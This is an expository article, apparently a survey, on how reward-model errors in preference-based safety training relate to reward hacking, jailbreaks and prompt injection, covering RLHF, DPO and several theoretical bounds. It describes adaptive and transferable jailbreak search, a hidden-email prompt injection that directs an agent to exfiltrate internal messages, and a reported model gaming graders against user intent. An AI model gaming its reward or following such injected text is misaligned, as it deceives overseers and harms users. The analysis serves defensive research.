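# Reward-model misspecification and the gap between safety training and real adversarial pressure

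## How safety training uses preference data, and what an adaptive attacker does

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies to the same prompt and the developer trains the model towards the kind of reply they prefer. The records of these comparisons are called preference data, and in some of them the judge is another AI system.

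Developers collect preference comparisons before releasing a model. An attacker writes prompts afterwards and can revise them each time the model refuses. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, attribute trained models' vulnerability to such attacks mainly to the reward, the score that stands in for human judgement during training. They argue that, for some prompts, a harmful reply receives a higher reward than a harmless one. The same failures could also occur because training never covered the attacker's prompt, or because it pushed the model in the right direction but not far enough. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the training works.

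### From collected prompts to a reward model

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues built, illustrates what happens to a request for a summary of a magazine article and to a request for instructions on forging an identity document.

The developer first needs prompts. OpenAI took most of them from customers trying earlier versions of the model in a test interface, with a cap of 200 prompts per user, and had its labellers write the rest. About 33,000 prompts went into the data for comparing replies. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. Text generation made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts and summarisation 4.2%, so the data contains many prompts similar to the one about the magazine article. It contains prompts similar to the forgery request only if a customer or labeller happened to write one.

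The model then writes several replies to each prompt and a labeller ranks them. OpenAI's labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine replies at a time, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons from each ranking. A typical pair for the magazine article is a faithful summary and a sloppy one. For the forgery request, the most important comparison is between a refusal and a reply that gives the instructions.

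From these pairs the developer fits a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt and a reply. The usual link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for predicting the outcome of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, the probability that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

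Suppose the refusal scores 3 and the forgery instructions score 1. The difference is 2, and the formula predicts that labellers will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

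### Training the language model against the reward

Next the developer trains the language model itself. It generates a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts for this step, without any labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as making the following quantity as large as possible:

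average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a copy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over replies that π produces, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used β = 0.05 in most of its runs of this kind. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on replies that the reference model was likely to write, and its scores are less reliable on other kinds of text. The penalty also keeps π from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

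This goal has an exact solution. The best possible model under it gives each reply the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the same product over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, training takes the reference model's habits and reweights them by the reward. Nobody can cheaply compute Z(x), since it runs over every text the model could write, so developers approach the solution by repeated sampling and adjustment.

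In a toy case, the forgery request has only two possible replies. The reference model gives the instructions 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, and the refusal scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(2), about 7.4, so the trained model refuses 65% of the time. With β = 0.5, it refuses 93% of the time. If an attacker rewords the request so that the reference model would comply 99% of the time, and the scores stay the same, the trained model refuses only 7% of the time at β = 1. The reward still ranks the replies correctly, but the 2-point difference is too small to outweigh the reference model's tendency to comply with that prompt.

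The size of this effect depends on β and the scale of the scores. At β = 0.05, the same 2 points would multiply the odds by exp(40), and the exact solution would practically never comply. But a real training run has a limited number of steps and prompts, so a finished model can be well short of the exact solution that training moves toward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. If the best model is the reference model reweighted by the reward, then the reward must equal β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The remaining expression predicts each label from the probabilities of the two language models, so the developer can train the language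 model directly on the labels. Each step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the current model still ranks wrongly. The weight on a pair starts at 50% and falls to about 2% once the preferred reply scores 4 higher than the rejected one.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding single-turn dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler code and steadier training as DPO's advantages. These advantages don't improve the labels, so the forgery request still has to be in the data, with the refusal marked as the better reply. For studying jailbreaks, DPO is more useful for the log ratio in its formula, called the implicit reward, which lets researchers infer a reward from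 a trained model when they have no access to the original reward.

### What developers now add to preference data

Safety training no longer relies only on human comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers were having language models label replies for harmlessness, with a short written rubric replacing most of the human work. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says its later training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches a written constitution. The same document lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Google's November 2025 *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data.

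OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering helps it follow written safety policies and resist attempts to get around them. OpenAI also trains the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, so training includes hostile prompts as well as customers' ordinary ones.

Training on fixed preference data is therefore only one part of how a 2026 model is made safe, and results about it should be applied to the other parts with some care. The other parts do share the basic difficulty, because a constitution or policy still needs a judge to decide how well a reply satisfies it, and that judge can be wrong about a particular prompt.

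### How a reward comes to rank replies wrongly

Xie and colleagues call a reward misspecified at prompt x if it gives a worse reply a higher score than a better one. A reward that is good in general can still be misspecified at particular prompts. For example, it may rank the replies to a plainly worded forgery request correctly but get the order wrong when the same request appears inside a long piece of fiction.

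One source of such errors is noise in the labels. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair had one right answer and labellers made mistakes independently, each label would be right about 84% of the time. This figure is rough, because labellers can disagree about two good summaries without either being mistaken. Random errors also tend to cancel out, so under the same assumptions a majority of three labellers would be right about 93% of the time. Noise does the most harm where labels are few, as they are likely to be for oddly phrased harmful requests in data drawn from ordinary customers.

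Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and then collecting more of them does not help. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI had its labellers put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful, because the alternative required design decisions that it left to later work. In the final evaluation, it had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A labeller who followed the training rule would have marked the forgery instructions as the better reply, and a thousand such labels would have trained the reward model to rank the replies in the wrong order with high confidence. Xie and colleagues add that malicious annotators could supply false labels on purpose.

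The third source is prompts unlike those in the data. The reward model has to extrapolate to these, and its ranking may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers whose work they had trained on and 69.6% for other labellers, a modest loss when only the labellers change. Those figures don't show how much accuracy is lost when the prompts change, and an attacker can make the prompts as different from the training data as he likes.

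Missing prompts cause a second problem. Training optimises an average over the collected prompts, so it does not directly shape the model's response to a prompt far from all of them, even if the reward model would have ranked the refusal first. A successful attack with an unusual prompt therefore does not by itself show that the reward was misspecified for that prompt. Xie and colleagues count poor generalisation to new prompts as a form of misspecification, which is reasonable for a reward inferred from the finished model's behaviour. Establishing that a separate reward model is misspecified requires checking its scores.

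### Reward hacking and jailbreaks

An error in the reward can cause trouble both during training and after release. Training changes the model while the prompts stay fixed. If the reward model overrates long, confident summaries, training will produce them whether or not they are accurate. This is called reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Once the model is released and no longer changing, a user can vary the prompt to find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse.

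Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the model from over-optimising the reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model did better when the penalty coefficient, β, was lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, while runs with smaller reward models did not improve. A better reward model seems to leave less to exploit. But a training penalty doesn't restrict what users type later. In the toy case above, a higher β made refusals rarer, because it held the trained model closer to a reference model that usually complied. A developer who raises β to prevent reward hacking may therefore make jailbreaks somewhat easier, at least where the reward ranks the replies correctly.

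Most of the literature studies only one of these problems. Work on training methods tends to treat an imperfect reward as something the model may exploit, and uses ordinary prompts. Work on jailbreaks usually starts from a finished model and rarely examines how its reward behaved during training. Xie and colleagues connect the two by describing a jailbreak as a search for prompts at which the reward is misspecified. Developers' documents cover both problems, but in separate chapters. Anthropic, for instance, found that Mythos 5 occasionally reasons about how to satisfy a grader in ways that go against the user's intent, and does so more often in training environments whose graders could be exploited. This finding is evidence about reward hacking, but only weak evidence about how the model responds to a hostile user.

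In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the victim is an honest user. The attacker hides instructions in something the user's AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells the agent to send out a company's recent internal messages. One planted text can affect every agent that reads it. OpenAI also uses "direct" prompt injection to describe a user trying to override the developer's instructions. Below, prompt injection means only the hidden, third-party kind.

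### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

The simplest way to test a model is with a fixed attack set, a list of attacks that someone wrote before the defence existed and does not revise in response to it. OpenAI built one for GPT-6 Astra from prompts that attacker models had produced against earlier GPT models. Because a new model may have trained on similar prompts, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also retests new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. Such tests are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but they cannot show what happens when the attacker responds to the new model.

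An adaptive attacker sends a prompt, reads the reply, and uses it to write the next prompt. OpenAI tests models with automated attackers that change strategy over several turns of conversation. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed. Anthropic warns that fixed test sets can create "a false sense of security", and later comparisons of fixed and adaptive tests support this warning.

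When an attacker can try repeatedly, the attack success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts to inject instructions into Mythos 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 0.45% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 8 of the 40 scenarios, or 20%. The per-scenario rate matters more when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

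How much an attacker can learn from each attempt depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can calculate how a small change in the prompt would alter the probability of a harmful reply. Researchers call this white-box access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. Grey-box access gives the attacker the probabilities of the model's outputs but not the weights. They can then tell which of two refused prompts came closer to producing a harmful reply, and keep working on that one. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the text of the replies, as an ordinary chat user does, and learns very little from a flat refusal.

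These levels of access overlap because attacks developed with more access can transfer to models that offer less. Xie and colleagues trained their attack generator using full access to a reference model and the target's output probabilities. They then used the resulting prompts on models for which they allowed themselves only text access, including OpenAI's closed GPT-4o.

Developers' tests can also be harsher than real attacks. Anthropic lets its adaptive attackers optimise directly against the test scenarios and gives them many attempts at each. Most real attackers do not know the details of the system they are attacking, and each further attempt makes them more likely to be noticed.

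## Mathematical results on learning from a fixed set of preferences

Learning theorists usually judge a trained model by its average loss, a measure of how bad its replies are, on prompts like those in the training data. Attackers choose different prompts, so a small average loss does not by itself protect against them. The protection depends on which prompts have high loss and how easily an attacker can find them.

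### The selection argument

Suppose a reward is wrong on 1% of prompts, and the trained model has an average loss of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all of the loss falls on the prompts where the reward is wrong, the average loss on those prompts is 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. An ordinary user sends one of these prompts about once in a hundred tries. An attacker who knows which prompts they are sends only those, which raises the average loss from 0.005 to 0.5.

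A less well-informed attacker can also raise the loss. If weak prompts make up a share α of ordinary traffic and a share q of the attacker's prompts, the average loss grows by a factor of q/α. With α = 0.01, an attacker who finds a weak prompt one time in five raises the average loss twentyfold, to 0.1.

Prompts on which a model fails are harder for the developer to notice when they are rarer. If a model fails completely on one prompt in 10,000, its average loss is only 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 90% chance of including none of the failures. Some prompts, such as strings of characters that no customer would type, almost never appear in ordinary traffic, so the average loss gives no information about how the model handles them.

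If the loss of 0.5 means that half of the replies to weak prompts are harmful, an attacker who draws prompts at random from ordinary traffic still needs 200 attempts on average to get one harmful reply. *Mission Impossible* (2024), a statistical analysis of jailbreaks, also measures the difficulty of an attack by the average number of attempts, which is 1/p when a prompt produces a harmful reply with probability p.

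The attacker's advantage therefore comes from search, which takes little effort when the weak prompts have something in common. For example, if the reward is wrong whenever a forgery request appears inside a long piece of fiction, an attacker who finds one such prompt can write many more. If the errors follow no pattern, finding one weak prompt doesn't help the attacker find others.

### Biased labels on rare prompts

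Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how much data a learner needs when labels are unreliable on a small set of prompts. The model has two possible worlds, which are the same for most prompts. On a hard set, a share α of all prompts, the reply that is better in one world is worse in the other. The learner must infer from comparison labels which world is real. The labels give only a weak signal on hard prompts, because they favour a given reply with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. Choosing the policy that suits the wrong world leads to an average loss of γ across all prompts.

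Gaikwad proves that after n rounds any learner has, in at least one of the two worlds, an expected shortfall of at least

(γ/4) × exp(−n α κ(ε)), where κ(ε) = 2ε × log((1 + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε))

The quantity κ(ε) is the KL divergence between the distributions of a hard-prompt label in the two worlds, so it measures how much one label helps to tell them apart. On average, at most a fraction α of the n rounds produce such a label, which limits the total evidence to nακ(ε). The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then implies that anyone choosing between the worlds on that much evidence errs with probability at least exp(−nακ(ε))/4, and each error adds a loss of γ.

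If α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, hard prompts are 1% of the total, labels on them split 60 to 40, and κ is about 0.081. The bound starts at 0.25γ with no data, falls to about 0.11γ at n = 1,000, and is below 0.0001γ at n = 10,000. It takes about 4,000 rounds to fall below 0.01γ, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,800 more.

This result is much milder than the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*, suggests. In the abstract, Gaikwad writes that a learner needs "exponentially many samples", but in the theorem the exponential describes how fast the guaranteed shortfall disappears as samples accumulate. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a permanent gap, although a lower bound near zero does not prove that the real shortfall is near zero.

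An earlier version of the paper stated a fixed gap of at least γ/5 for learners with a limited number of queries. In that version, γ was the distance of each reward on a hard prompt from the midpoint, so choosing the wrong world reduced the reward by 2αγ on average. With α = 0.01, that is 0.02γ, a tenth of the stated minimum.

In the revised version, γ is an average over all prompts, so it cannot exceed α if rewards run from 0 to 1. In the example above, the guaranteed shortfall at n = 1,000 is then at most about 0.0011. A developer who cares about average quality could ignore a shortfall that small, but all of it falls on the hard 1% of prompts. For an attacker who sends only those prompts, it can be as large as 0.11. Gaikwad's bound therefore matters for safety mainly because attackers can select the hard prompts.

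#### What n counts, and what the oracle adds

In each round of the proof, a prompt arrives at random from the ordinary distribution and the learner decides whether to ask for a label, so n counts all prompts drawn, including those that never receive a label. This reasonably describes a developer who collects customers' prompts, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, but not one who deliberately writes hostile prompts. If every prompt came from the hard set, α would be 1 and the formula would give about 40 rounds instead of 4,000. Finding weak prompts therefore helps the defender as much as the attacker, provided the defender finds them before the data is fixed.

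Gaikwad also considers a "calibration oracle", a device that indicates whether a prompt belongs to the hard set. The learner draws prompts until the oracle has flagged enough of them, asks for labels on those alone, and follows the majority. In the same example, this method needs about 230 labels and about 23,000 drawn prompts to reduce the shortfall to a hundredth of γ. That 23,000 is more than the 4,000 that the lower bound requires for a learner without an oracle, and both numbers grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), although the abstract presents the oracle as a way past an exponential barrier.

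The oracle's main benefit is saving labels. Without it, a learner could label every prompt and take the overall majority. If labels on the other 99% of prompts are coin flips, their noise hides most of the signal, and reaching the same precision takes around 2.3 million labels, 10,000 times as many as with the oracle. The saving is therefore large but not exponential.

#### When the labels cannot separate the worlds

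All of these calculations assume that the two worlds produce different labels. Suppose there are only two replies, A and B. In one world A is better and labellers favour the better reply, so they choose A 60% of the time. In the other B is better but labellers favour the worse reply, so they again choose A 60% of the time. Because the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, κ is zero and no value of n helps. Whatever rule the learner uses, it loses at least γ/2 in one of the worlds.

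This case fits Gaikwad's comparison of biased feedback to a compass that points the wrong way in certain regions. A traveller with only the compass cannot discover the fault by reading it more often. The case also fits the InstructGPT labelling rule that put helpfulness first on harmful requests, because the resulting labels resemble those of people who sincerely prefer forgery instructions. An oracle that only marks the region doesn't help either, since it doesn't show the direction of the bias. Finding the direction requires independent evidence, which could come from the separately adjudicated comparisons that Gaikwad suggests using to estimate the bias on flagged prompts.

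So a gap can persist with any amount of data, because of the missing evidence rather than the theorem's exponent. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) instead derives a permanent gap from the limited amount of information that a person's feedback can carry. Suppose that what a person wants is one of M equally likely possibilities, and that feedback conveys at most C bits about it. Then, by Fano's inequality, a basic result of information theory, the learner's error rate is at least 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M. With 1,024 possibilities and 3 bits of feedback, the learner is wrong at least 60% of the time.

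Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot get below this floor, but in the model the learner acts on only one piece of feedback about each target. Ten people giving independent feedback about the same target could together convey up to 30 bits, which would remove the floor. The result holds where further labels add no new information, for example because all labellers overlook the same kind of error. This is close to the inverted-label case, in which everyone's labels are wrong in the same direction.

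### Honest labels and poor choices

A reward learned from honest labels can also misdirect training if some replies have too few labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this in a setting that favours the learner. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The true reward is a weighted sum, with bounded weights, of d known features of the prompt and reply. The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the observed labels most probable.

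For the kinds of comparison in the data, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so it tends to zero as the number of labels, n, grows. Zhu and colleagues then let a policy choose the reply with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. They measure its regret, the difference in true reward between the best reply and the one chosen. In some cases the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

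A reward model can have a small average error and still lead a policy to choose a worse reply. Suppose that labellers compare replies A and B 10,000 times, but compare reply C with A only once. If C's true reward is 1 point lower than A's, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 27% chance that the labeller prefers C anyway. If so, maximum likelihood places C as far above A as the bounds on reward allow, because no other label contradicts it. The average error over all comparisons remains tiny, since C appears in only one of them, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward picks C every time. Another 10,000 comparisons of A and B would not change this, while a few dozen of A and C would probably correct the mistake.

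*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports the same pattern in a simulation. As the sample grew, the error in the estimated reward fell, but the regret of the policy that maximised that reward stayed constant.

Optimising a policy for the highest score tends to produce replies whose scores are too high by accident, however rare such replies are in the data. The attacker in the selection argument causes much the same problem by searching over prompts instead of replies.

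#### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues address this by being pessimistic about replies with little data. The learner finds a range of reward functions consistent with the labels and scores each policy by the lowest reward it would receive under any of them. In the example, a single label leaves C's reward so uncertain that its lowest plausible value falls below A's, so the policy stays with A. If the data meet a coverage condition, the pessimistic policy's regret falls in proportion to √(d/n).

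Coverage means that the data contain enough examples of the behaviour in question. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), an account of the theory of learning from data collected in advance, maximising an estimated reward requires good coverage of every policy the learner might choose. A pessimistic method requires good coverage only of the policy it has to match. The theory favours pessimism because this requirement is much weaker.

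The guarantee is hard to carry over to language models. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out that it requires rewards within known limits, which a neural network's scores may exceed, and concludes that this prevents practical use of the method. Even the weaker coverage condition fails on the unfamiliar prompts attackers use. If the data contain nothing like a given prompt, they don't cover the good reply any better than the bad one, so there is no well-covered policy to use as a standard of comparison.

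Developers use a cruder kind of pessimism. Zhu and colleagues note that the regularisation in InstructGPT's training can play this role, since penalising the policy for moving away from the reference model also keeps it close to replies that the data cover. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study when such a penalty is enough. They start with a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and they call the proxy hacked if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when cars drive normally, but the correlation breaks down when training maximises speed.

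Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the imperfect reward minus a suitable penalty is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the two rewards are more strongly correlated. They recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, the average squared change in relative probability. In tasks with many steps, they apply it to the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. Across four realistic settings, including RLHF, their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty.

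The choice of divergence affects how heavily a model is penalized for concentrating on rare errors in the reward. Suppose training moves all of a model's probability onto replies that the reference model gives 1% of the time, keeping their relative proportions. The KL divergence is then log(100), or 4.6, and the chi-squared divergence is 99. For replies that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times, the figures are 9.2 and 9,999. Making the error 100 times rarer therefore only doubles the KL penalty, but it multiplies the chi-squared penalty by about 100. The average loss in the selection argument rises with rarity at the same rate as the chi-squared penalty.

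But a penalty of either kind restricts the model's replies, not the prompts attackers send. Zhu and colleagues also average regret over the distribution the training prompts came from. Their guarantee, like the one in *Correlated Proxies*, is much more relevant to reward hacking than to jailbreaks.

### Behaviour that training weakens but does not remove

A reward can rank every pair of replies correctly and still leave harmful behaviour within an attacker's reach, if training against it doesn't push hard enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyse this possibility with a framework that they call Behaviour Expectation Bounds. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of what it writes. They then describe the model's distribution over text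 as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight w and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − w:

P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

The components correspond to different kinds of writing in the training data and need not be separate parts of the network. In this picture, safety training makes w very small. A prompt s then changes the balance between the components according to Bayes' rule:

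odds of the bad component after s = (w / (1 − w)) × (P_bad(s) / P_good(s))

A prompt much more typical of the bad component therefore makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. Suppose that w is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by e⁵, about 148. The probability of the bad component is then about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three, and 99.8% after four.

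The main theorem makes this general. Let d be the smallest average amount by which one more sentence raises the log odds. Then some prompt brings the model's average score to within t of the level that the bad component is certain not to exceed, and it needs no more than this many sentences:

(log(1/w) + log(1/t) + log 4) / d

The number of sentences needed depends on w only through its logarithm, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds 1.4 sentences when d = 5. To keep the bad component unlikely after 100 such sentences, w must be below e⁻⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁻²¹⁷. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training that weakens a behaviour without fully removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts. They add that limiting prompt length could, in theory, offer some protection.

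They also calculate how three common safeguards change the required prompt length. If the developer places fixed instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt. If the system generates n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the required length grows by only log(n)/d sentences, which is less than one sentence for 100 replies when d = 5.

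#### What the theorem assumes

Assuming a mixture does not restrict the theorem, because any distribution over text can be written as one. The substantive assumptions are that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from the good component's text however long the prompt becomes. An extension allows this difference to shrink slowly as the prompt grows.

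The theorem assumes that the model contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt, and this assumption already contains much of the conclusion. A language model gives almost every text, including harmful text, some tiny probability, but this does not imply that it has such a component. Training might instead teach the model to return to refusing even after pages of hostile text. If it always fully recovered in this way, no such component would exist and the theorem would not apply. Whether safety training produces anything like this is an empirical question.

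Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model that Meta trained with RLHF. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to misbehave as a stand-in. From the first few sentences of the copy's text, they estimated that log(1/w)/d was about 3. The chat model lost its good behaviour after roughly that many sentences, and a default set of aligning instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments, they estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With t = 0.1, these ranges imply prompts of one to seven sentences.

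The same method gave a d about five times smaller for the version of the model without RLHF. This suggests that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. They tested one family of models for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model that adopts an unpleasant attitude after three sentences may still refuse to explain how to forge a passport.

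#### Existence and cost

A proof that some prompt exists doesn't show how hard it is for an attacker to find. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but people rely on these locks because trying every combination takes too long. Cryptography works on the same principle. Wolf and colleagues' construction draws prompts from the bad component, which they acknowledge nobody has access to in real applications.

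An extension of the theorem shows that once the prompts are long enough, most prompts drawn from the bad component succeed, so an attacker does not need to find one rare string. The experiments also show that a fine-tuned copy of the model can serve as the source of these prompts. But someone who can fine-tune a copy to misbehave already has a misbehaving model and gains little by attacking the original. The method would be valuable to an attacker if prompts from a weak open model also worked on a stronger closed one, but the Llama experiments did not test that.

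Prompts of this kind may also be easy to detect. They work because P_bad(s) is much larger than P_good(s), so a separate classifier that estimated this ratio could block them. The theorem concerns a model with fixed weights that answers every prompt, so it does not limit what such a classifier could achieve.

*Mission Impossible* contains a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which has a similar gap. It shows that an attacker who may change a request only within set limits can find a jailbreak with high probability, as long as safety training has not concentrated the model in an extremely safe region. The paper counts a prompt as a jailbreak if it produces harmful content with a probability above a threshold p, where p is meant to be very small. A threshold of one in a million would satisfy this definition, and the attacker would then need up to a million calls for each harmful reply,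 on top of the work of finding the prompt. Most services would notice long before that. Existence theorems are therefore best read as limits on what training can guarantee, while tests on released systems measure how much effort attacks take.

### Generalising from some requirements to others

The results so far concern errors in a single reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing that reward with a large collection of requirements and asks whether a model that satisfies some of them will satisfy the rest. Its framework, Aligned-PAC, extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how well performance on a sample carries over to new examples.

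A requirement has three parts: a loss function, a distribution of examples, and a threshold τ for acceptable average loss. For a chat model, one requirement might concern accurate summaries of magazine articles and another might concern refusing forgery requests inside fiction. The requirements come from a population T, and the goal is to make the following probability as small as possible:

probability, over requirements drawn from T, that the model's average loss exceeds τ

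Once the summaries meet their threshold, improving them further adds no reward, so better summaries cannot compensate for forged passports as they could in an ordinary average. A requirement's weight also no longer depends on how often customers raise the matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that imitates human drivers. It can improve its average score by predicting routine trajectories more accurately while handling rare hazards worse. In their framework, the developer can make hazards a separate requirement and choose its weight.

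#### What testing can certify

The firmest results concern testing a finished model on fresh requirements. Suppose a developer wants evidence that the model violates no more than 1% of requirements by a margin above 0.1. The developer draws 600 requirements at random, tests the model on 35 fresh examples of each (21,000 in all), and accepts it only if it meets every threshold. A model that violates more than 1% of requirements by that margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. Lowering the 1% limit to 0.1% raises the number of requirements to about 6,000.

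A developer may instead want to estimate how much worse the model does on the whole population of requirements than on those used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that halving the error of this estimate takes about four times as many requirements and four times as many examples, and that in general no method can do substantially better.

The selection argument also applies to these certificates, because they are averages too. If 1% of requirements are allowed to fail, an attacker can concentrate on those. Within a requirement that the model meets, an attacker can concentrate on the examples with the highest loss. Setting a very low threshold for dangerous requests reduces the second problem, but verifying that the model meets it takes many more examples.

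The definitions can cover attacks, because a loss function may depend on the model as well as on the example. A requirement could therefore measure whether a particular automated attacker with a fixed budget succeeds against the model on a given harmful goal. Passing would be evidence about that attacker, even if it adapts its prompts to the model's replies, but not about a different attacker or one with a larger budget.

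#### What training can guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method, which they call proxy-boosting. It trains a model on a weighted mix of requirements, raises the weight of those with the greatest losses, and repeats. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each use. They prove that this system meets every training requirement if some single model can satisfy almost all requirements by a margin and each round of training comes close to the best possible result for the current weights.

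Either condition may fail. If some requirements conflict, as full helpfulness and strict refusal might on ambiguous requests, no model satisfies them all by a margin. Training may also fall short of the best result, and the proof does not help in that case. The number of rounds is another practical obstacle, since each round produces a model. With 600 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and 95% confidence, the theorem shows that about 30,000 rounds are sufficient, though fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee covers only the average over the random choice of model, so a user who asks repeatedly may reach a weaker one.

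The method's guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the question that motivates the framework: how many training requirements a learner needs before success on them carries over to unseen ones. This is easy to answer for a small, finite list of candidate models. They note that for large neural networks, even the ordinary theory often gives bounds too loose to explain how well the networks generalise to new examples.

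These results are also relative to the population T, which somebody has to construct. Thousands of near-identical requirements about forgery would reveal nothing about prompt injection. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but warn that the agent might share blind spots with the model under test. They add that a generator that responds to the model's behaviour may find more informative requirements. However, their proofs assume independent draws from a fixed population, so they don't cover a generator that adapts to the model, as an attacker does.

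## Experiments that attack reward models directly

A reward model can be accurate on average and badly wrong about particular replies. Experimenters measure how large these errors are by searching for them. They optimise text until the reward model gives it a high score, then check its quality against a better measure. This may be a person's judgement, a larger reward model that stands in for the true reward, or, in mathematics, the known answer to a problem. If the score rises but quality by the better measure does not, the search has found an error.

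Nearly all of these searches vary the reply and keep the prompt fixed, as training does. Jailbreakers vary the prompt instead, so the results are limited evidence about jailbreaks.

### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave this design its standard form in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

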